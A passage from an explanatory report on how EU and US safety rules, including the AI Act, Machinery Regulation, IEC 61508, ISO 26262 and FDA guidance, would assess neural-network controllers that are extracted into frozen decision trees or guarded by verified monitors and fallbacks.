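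120magl reports that the proposed European rules exclude systems that could fail catastrophically. If the final rules keep this exclusion, EASA would have to clarify whether it judges the network with or without its monitor. mefby describes another route in Proposed Issue 03, which would allow a reduction of one level for a system that makes flying safer overall, but not for the most catastrophic failures. This reduction would be based on the system's benefits and would not depend on a fallback.

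Dmitriev and colleagues worked through a similar design for their airport signs. A version that only informs the pilot could be at DAL D, but one that can brake the aircraft automatically needs DAL C. To reach DAL C, they used two different networks at DAL D and a monitor that compares their outputs. Different people built the networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The requirements also included different hardware.

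If the two networks disagree about the type of sign or its position, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues measured agreement on position by dividing the area where the two predicted boxes overlap by the total area they cover. They set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. A higher minimum would catch more errors but would also make the system unavailable more often.

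The study's title calls the system "certifiable", but this is its designers' assessment, and no authority has certified it. The design is easier to defend than a controller would be, because a sign detector can stop giving answers and leave the pilot to look out of the window. A flight controller must always output something, so it needs a fallback as well as a monitor.

If that fallback is an extracted tree, its classification matters again, because a fallback for a catastrophic hazard needs DAL A and EASA doesn't currently accept machine-learning models above DAL C. If EASA counts the tree as a machine-learning model, the combined system would have the same limit as the tree alone. A conventional fallback that an engineer derives from the equations of motion avoids this problem, and may be worth using even if it performs somewhat worse than the tree.

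## What the rules for cars, machinery, medical devices and AI systems require

Outside aviation, a team that replaces a network with a frozen tree has to find out what the assessor will examine, whether different rules apply to the tree than to the network, and whether the assessor will give any credit for a verified fallback. In the EU, much depends on whether the tree counts as an AI system, because the AI Act covers many kinds of product.

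### Is an extracted tree an AI system?

The AI Act is a 2024 law that regulates AI systems sold or used in the EU. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings (*Article 3*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

A tree that compares a drone's pitch rate with 2.37 doesn't infer anything in the ordinary sense of the word. It also resembles software that the preamble to the EU AI Act leaves out. According to *Recital 12*, the definition of an AI system should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

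The Commission reads "infers" more broadly in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), applying the word to building a system as well as using it. A system can qualify as an AI system because its developers used an AI technique, such as supervised or reinforcement learning, to derive the model from data. It doesn't have to keep learning afterwards.

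A tree from VIPER fits this reading because an algorithm learned its thresholds, so its rules don't come from people alone. The tree also acts without human intervention and controls a physical machine. It still fits if the team discards the network before shipping, because the team used the network to build the tree.

The Commission lists several exclusions that a team might try to use:

| Exclusion | The Commission's example | Does it help an extracted tree? |
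|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | Filtering a customer database | No. There must be no learning at any stage of the life cycle |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches moves and scores positions by fixed rules | No. The tree's rules come from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | Probably not, unless the tree does no better than a trivial rule |
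| Faster versions of established optimization methods | Learned approximations inside a weather simulation | Perhaps, if the tree imitates an established method |

The last exclusion could matter for a tree that imitates a conventional controller, like the one Bastani and colleagues used to stabilize cart-pole. A team could argue that such a tree only approximates an established calculation. But the Commission's examples are about computing speed, and it contrasts them with systems that adjust how they make decisions. The argument is much weaker for a tree that imitates a newly trained neural policy, because such a policy isn't an established method.

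Trees that a team builds without learning from data are harder to classify. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but it also gives a chess program that searches as an example of software outside the definition. A tree found by exhaustive search could therefore be classified either way. The same doubt applies to trees from dtControl, which compresses a table calculated from equations of motion.

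An engineer could also study an extracted tree and then write a new controller, choosing each threshold from the physics of the machine. It would be easier to argue that this controller consists of human rules. The guidelines don't specify how much human work is enough, but the argument would be weak if the engineer merely approved the learned thresholds.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning. The Commission also wants each system judged on its own architecture and function rather than classified automatically. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025), which discusses the draft guidelines, notes that the definition leaves many questions unanswered and that the recital doesn't fully resolve them. Still, a team that ships a tree extracted from a network should plan on the AI Act's definition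 of an AI system covering it.

### When the AI Act's high-risk duties apply

The Act imposes no duties for most systems that meet its definition of an AI system. Its demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, which include two groups that matter for controllers. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is systems for uses listed in Annex III, including safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas and electricity.

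An amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties:

- Annex III uses: **2 December 2027**
- AI in regulated products: **2 August 2028**

The Omnibus also limits the Act's effect on some products. Medical devices remain under the Act's full high-risk regime. For cars, aircraft and now machinery, legislators work the requirements into the product rules instead, so a team building a car controller won't apply most of the Act's high-risk articles directly.

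Older designs have a grace period. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a type before the deadline, it can keep selling that type under the old rules until the design changes significantly. Extracting a new tree might count as a significant change, since it can alter every threshold, but retraining the network in the laboratory would not if the product keeps the old tree. When the network itself ships behind a monitor, retraining it changes the product even if the monitor's proof still holds.

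How the team built the tree also affects the team's duties. The Act's quality requirements cover training, validation and testing data if a high-risk system involves training a model with data, and only testing data otherwise. For a VIPER tree, the team would need evidence about the network's recorded decisions, even though the closed-loop proof doesn't depend on them. The team might avoid this work with a tree compressed from a formally synthesized table.

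### How the AI Act treats a fallback

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and allows developers to achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback can therefore help meet the robustness requirement, but the Act doesn't set a formula for reducing the other requirements when a system has one.

A fallback might also keep the network out of the high-risk category. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that only optimizes performance isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

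Suppose a network makes a gas-heating plant more efficient, and a conventional monitor prevents the pressure from exceeding a limit. The monitor is clearly a safety component. If the network outputs a dangerous command, the monitor blocks it, so the team could argue that the network's failure doesn't endanger anyone. An assessor could answer that the network would be dangerous without the monitor. The text doesn't settle whether to judge the failure with or without the monitor.

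If the fallback is an extracted tree, the argument may exempt the network but not the tree. The tree is meant to prevent harm, so it would be a safety component and probably also an AI system. A conventional fallback avoids this problem, as it does in aviation.

### Machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers products such as factory robots and driverless warehouse vehicles. It requires an assessment of the machine or of a separately sold safety component, including software.

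Manufacturers can often assess conventional safety software themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need third-party assessment. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) quotes the rule as applying "in respect only of those systems", so the outside assessor doesn't have to examine the rest of the machine.

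The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers models that learned during development and then stopped. It includes frozen reinforcement-learning systems and combinations of several learned models. Intertek reasons that learned systems, whether or not they continue to learn, respond to new situations differently from conventional programs.

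Intertek cites no authority for this reading, and the Regulation's wording partly supports a narrower one. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, but a frozen tree's behaviour does not evolve. The Regulation also forbids dangerous changes to settings or rules during a machine's "learning phase", which suggests its drafters were thinking of machines that change in use.

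Intertek's reasoning is also stronger for a large network than for a small tree, because an engineer can list every response a small tree can give. But "partially self-evolving" is vague enough that a manufacturer who assesses its own extracted tree takes a legal risk. A written opinion from a notified body, an organization authorized to carry out third-party assessments, would cost little compared with a recall, though it wouldn't bind a court.

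A closed-loop proof helps more with the technical requirements than with the classification. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. An invariant set inside that space is direct evidence that the system meets this requirement, if the proof's model is accurate. The team would also have to make the machine correctable at all times and keep safety-related decision data for a year. A tree's decision record can be very short, since the measured inputs and the leaf number identify the whole decision.

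These provisions give no separate credit for a verified fallback, but it can help meet the general requirement that errors in control logic must not cause hazards. It may also take the network out of the third-party category, which covers only systems that ensure safety functions. If the network chooses a warehouse robot's route and a conventional monitor stops the robot near people, the manufacturer can argue that only the monitor ensures safety. That argument fails if the network also detects whether a person is present.

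The Omnibus requires the Commission to add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Regulation becomes the primary technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards. A team launching a robot in 2027 may therefore need an outside assessment before the detailed AI requirements exist.

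### Functional safety and IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It assesses a **safety function**, such as stopping a robot arm when someone enters its workspace, from the sensor to the motor or brake. Each function receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much it must reduce risk.

The current edition dates from 2010 and has no specific rule for a frozen tree. It advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, but a tree that controls a machine isn't correcting faults in its own software. A team can therefore try to develop the tree as conventional software, though it would face the same difficulty over learned thresholds as in aviation.

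The standards ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the functional safety of machine controls. Intertek (2025) points out that they were designed for behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable, not for non-deterministic logic. A frozen tree and an ordinary frozen network are both repeatable. The tree's advantage is that a team can define its behaviour completely and trace it to requirements.

Fallbacks fit IEC 61508 well because the standard separates a machine's ordinary control system from the safety system that protects people. If the two are independent, the control system doesn't need a safety integrity level (SIL), but the team then cannot claim that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, however reliable it is.

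Suppose a robot arm is allowed to cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. If its network fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the safety system has to prevent at least 99 of every 100 accidents, which roughly corresponds to SIL 2. Showing even that failure rate for the network with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, or 34 years of running. Simulation can supply those hours only if the simulator is realistic.

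The calculation changes if the network needs correction more than once a year, because IEC 61508 then sets the safety system's limit in dangerous failures per hour. In this example, the monitor and fallback would have to have less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is SIL 3. A network that often proposes unsafe actions therefore makes the safety system more expensive, even if the fallback catches all of them.

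The newer technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses AI directly. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions. The report distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, AI used only in development, and AI outside the safety function that can still increase how often that function is needed. A network used only to train a tree belongs to the second group. A network behind a monitor belongs to the third if it is sufficiently separate from the monitor.

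TR 5469 also sorts AI components by whether existing functional-safety methods can be applied to them. A small tree with a complete proof could plausibly fall into the easiest class. But a technical report gives only guidance, so an assessor doesn't have to accept that classification.

### Cars: dividing the requirement

ISO 26262 adapts functional safety to road vehicles. Assessors start with a vehicle function, such as automatic braking, and assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management get the label QM. Manufacturers widely use the standard to show that they developed a system responsibly, although it isn't a law.

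Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers conventional software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI elements, including on evidence about data, the model's limits and its behaviour in service. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/PAS 8800 has a rule for a tree extracted from a network. A manufacturer could treat the tree as conventional software under Part 6 of ISO 26262, and reviewers could inspect its complete logic. An assessor could still ask for ISO/PAS 8800 evidence because the tree's rules came from data. Until practice settles, it is probably best to agree early with the assessor on how to treat the tree and to use ISO/PAS 8800 to check for gaps. The extraction tool may need no qualification under ISO 26262 if later checks would almost certainly catch its errors, much as in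 aviation.

**ASIL decomposition** is the formal way to divide a safety requirement between a network and a monitor. It replaces one requirement with two redundant ones, each of which must be enough to meet the original requirement by itself. For ASIL D, the permitted divisions are:

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM |

Suppose a car must never accelerate when an obstacle is inside its stopping distance, and the hazard is rated ASIL D. A network controls the car, and a monitor blocks acceleration and brakes when necessary. The monitor is the safety mechanism, so it should get the higher level. The usual choice would be ASIL D for the monitor and fallback, and QM for the network.

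As in aviation, the manufacturer also has to show that the controller and the monitor are sufficiently independent. If both get the obstacle's distance from one camera, that camera would need to meet ASIL D itself, or the monitor would need another sensor.

Decomposition greatly lowers the integrity level required of the network in this example, but it doesn't suit every requirement. Pedestrian recognition can't be split between a neural network and a monitor that can't recognize pedestrians, because the monitor couldn't meet the requirement alone. It is unsettled how much ISO/PAS 8800 evidence a network still needs after it has been reduced to QM.

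ISO 26262 deals mainly with faults, but a controller can cause harm while working as designed. The tree in the earlier example that brakes 0.2 seconds too late may contain no coding error. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such insufficient performance. A team that replaces a network with a weaker tree may therefore find it easier to produce conventional software evidence but harder to produce evidence for ISO 21448.

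### Medical devices: what changes after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device, including its software, for its intended use. Many devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. After clearance, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

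When a tree controls an insulin pump, the manufacturer can retrain the original network without changing the device, as long as it leaves the tree alone. If it extracts a new tree for the pump, the dosing decisions may change, so the manufacturer has to assess whether a new 510(k) is necessary. A proof that blood sugar stays within a range is useful evidence, but the manufacturer still has to make that assessment.

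The FDA can approve certain changes in advance through a **predetermined change control plan**. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that fit it without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

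A tree suits such a plan well because the manufacturer can set precise conditions for release. For example, it might commit to shipping a new tree only if the closed-loop proof succeeds, the tree has at most 50 tests, and glucose control in a fixed set of simulated patients is no worse than before. The FDA would still have to accept the patient model and the limits. A network behind a monitor could use a similar plan, with performance tests for the network and an unchanged proof for the monitor.

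The FDA's 2023 guidance on software submissions has two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies if a software failure could probably cause death or serious injury. A failure in an insulin controller can do that whether the controller is a tree with 15 tests or a neural network with a million weights, so switching to a small tree doesn't automatically lower the documentation level. It does shorten the required descriptions, code reviews and tests.

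In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks for information about the model, its data and its performance. The guidance covers software that uses an AI model, so it would probably apply to a learned tree. Before submitting, a manufacturer can ask the FDA whether a proof can replace some of the evidence about training data.

Adding a fallback doesn't lower the FDA's documentation level from Enhanced to Basic, because the FDA sets that level by the risk before any protective measures. IEC 62304, a medical-software standard that the FDA recognizes, however, allows a lower software safety class if a measure outside the software system reduces the risk. An independent monitor could qualify, but only if it runs outside that system.

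The EU could classify the same pump more strictly. Its medical-device rules put closed-loop treatment devices, such as automated insulin systems, in the highest risk class, which requires third-party assessment. If the learned tree is an AI system, the AI Act's full high-risk regime will therefore probably apply to it from August 2028. For other products, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that a high-risk AI system doesn't by itself make third-party assessment necessary where product law allows self-assessment using harmonized standards.

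### Where the regimes agree and where they differ

| Regime | What the assessor examines | Does a frozen tree change the rules? | Does a verified fallback earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI system, including how the team built it | Probably not, if the tree learned from data | Yes for robustness; unclear for classification |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine or safety component | Unclear, because "self-evolving" has no definition | No set reduction, but it may keep the network out of the third-party category |
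| IEC 61508 | The complete safety function | Possibly, if the assessor accepts it as conventional software | Yes, if it is independent |
| ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The vehicle function and its elements | Unsettled | Yes, through decomposition |
| FDA | The device and its intended use | Probably not | Not for the documentation level; possibly under IEC 62304 |

All of these rules require an assessment of the product that reaches the user, and none has a special category for extracted trees. The team must also show that its model of the machine, road or patient is realistic.

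The main difference is what triggers the stricter rules. Under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the trigger is how the software was developed, so a tree with three tests can fall under them because an algorithm learned those tests. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the FDA's documentation levels start from the harm a failure could cause, so replacing the network with a tree changes the available evidence more than the required rigour. A tree is therefore most useful where the assessor will accept its proof, and a network with a fallback where the rules allow independent protection to reduce the demands on the network.
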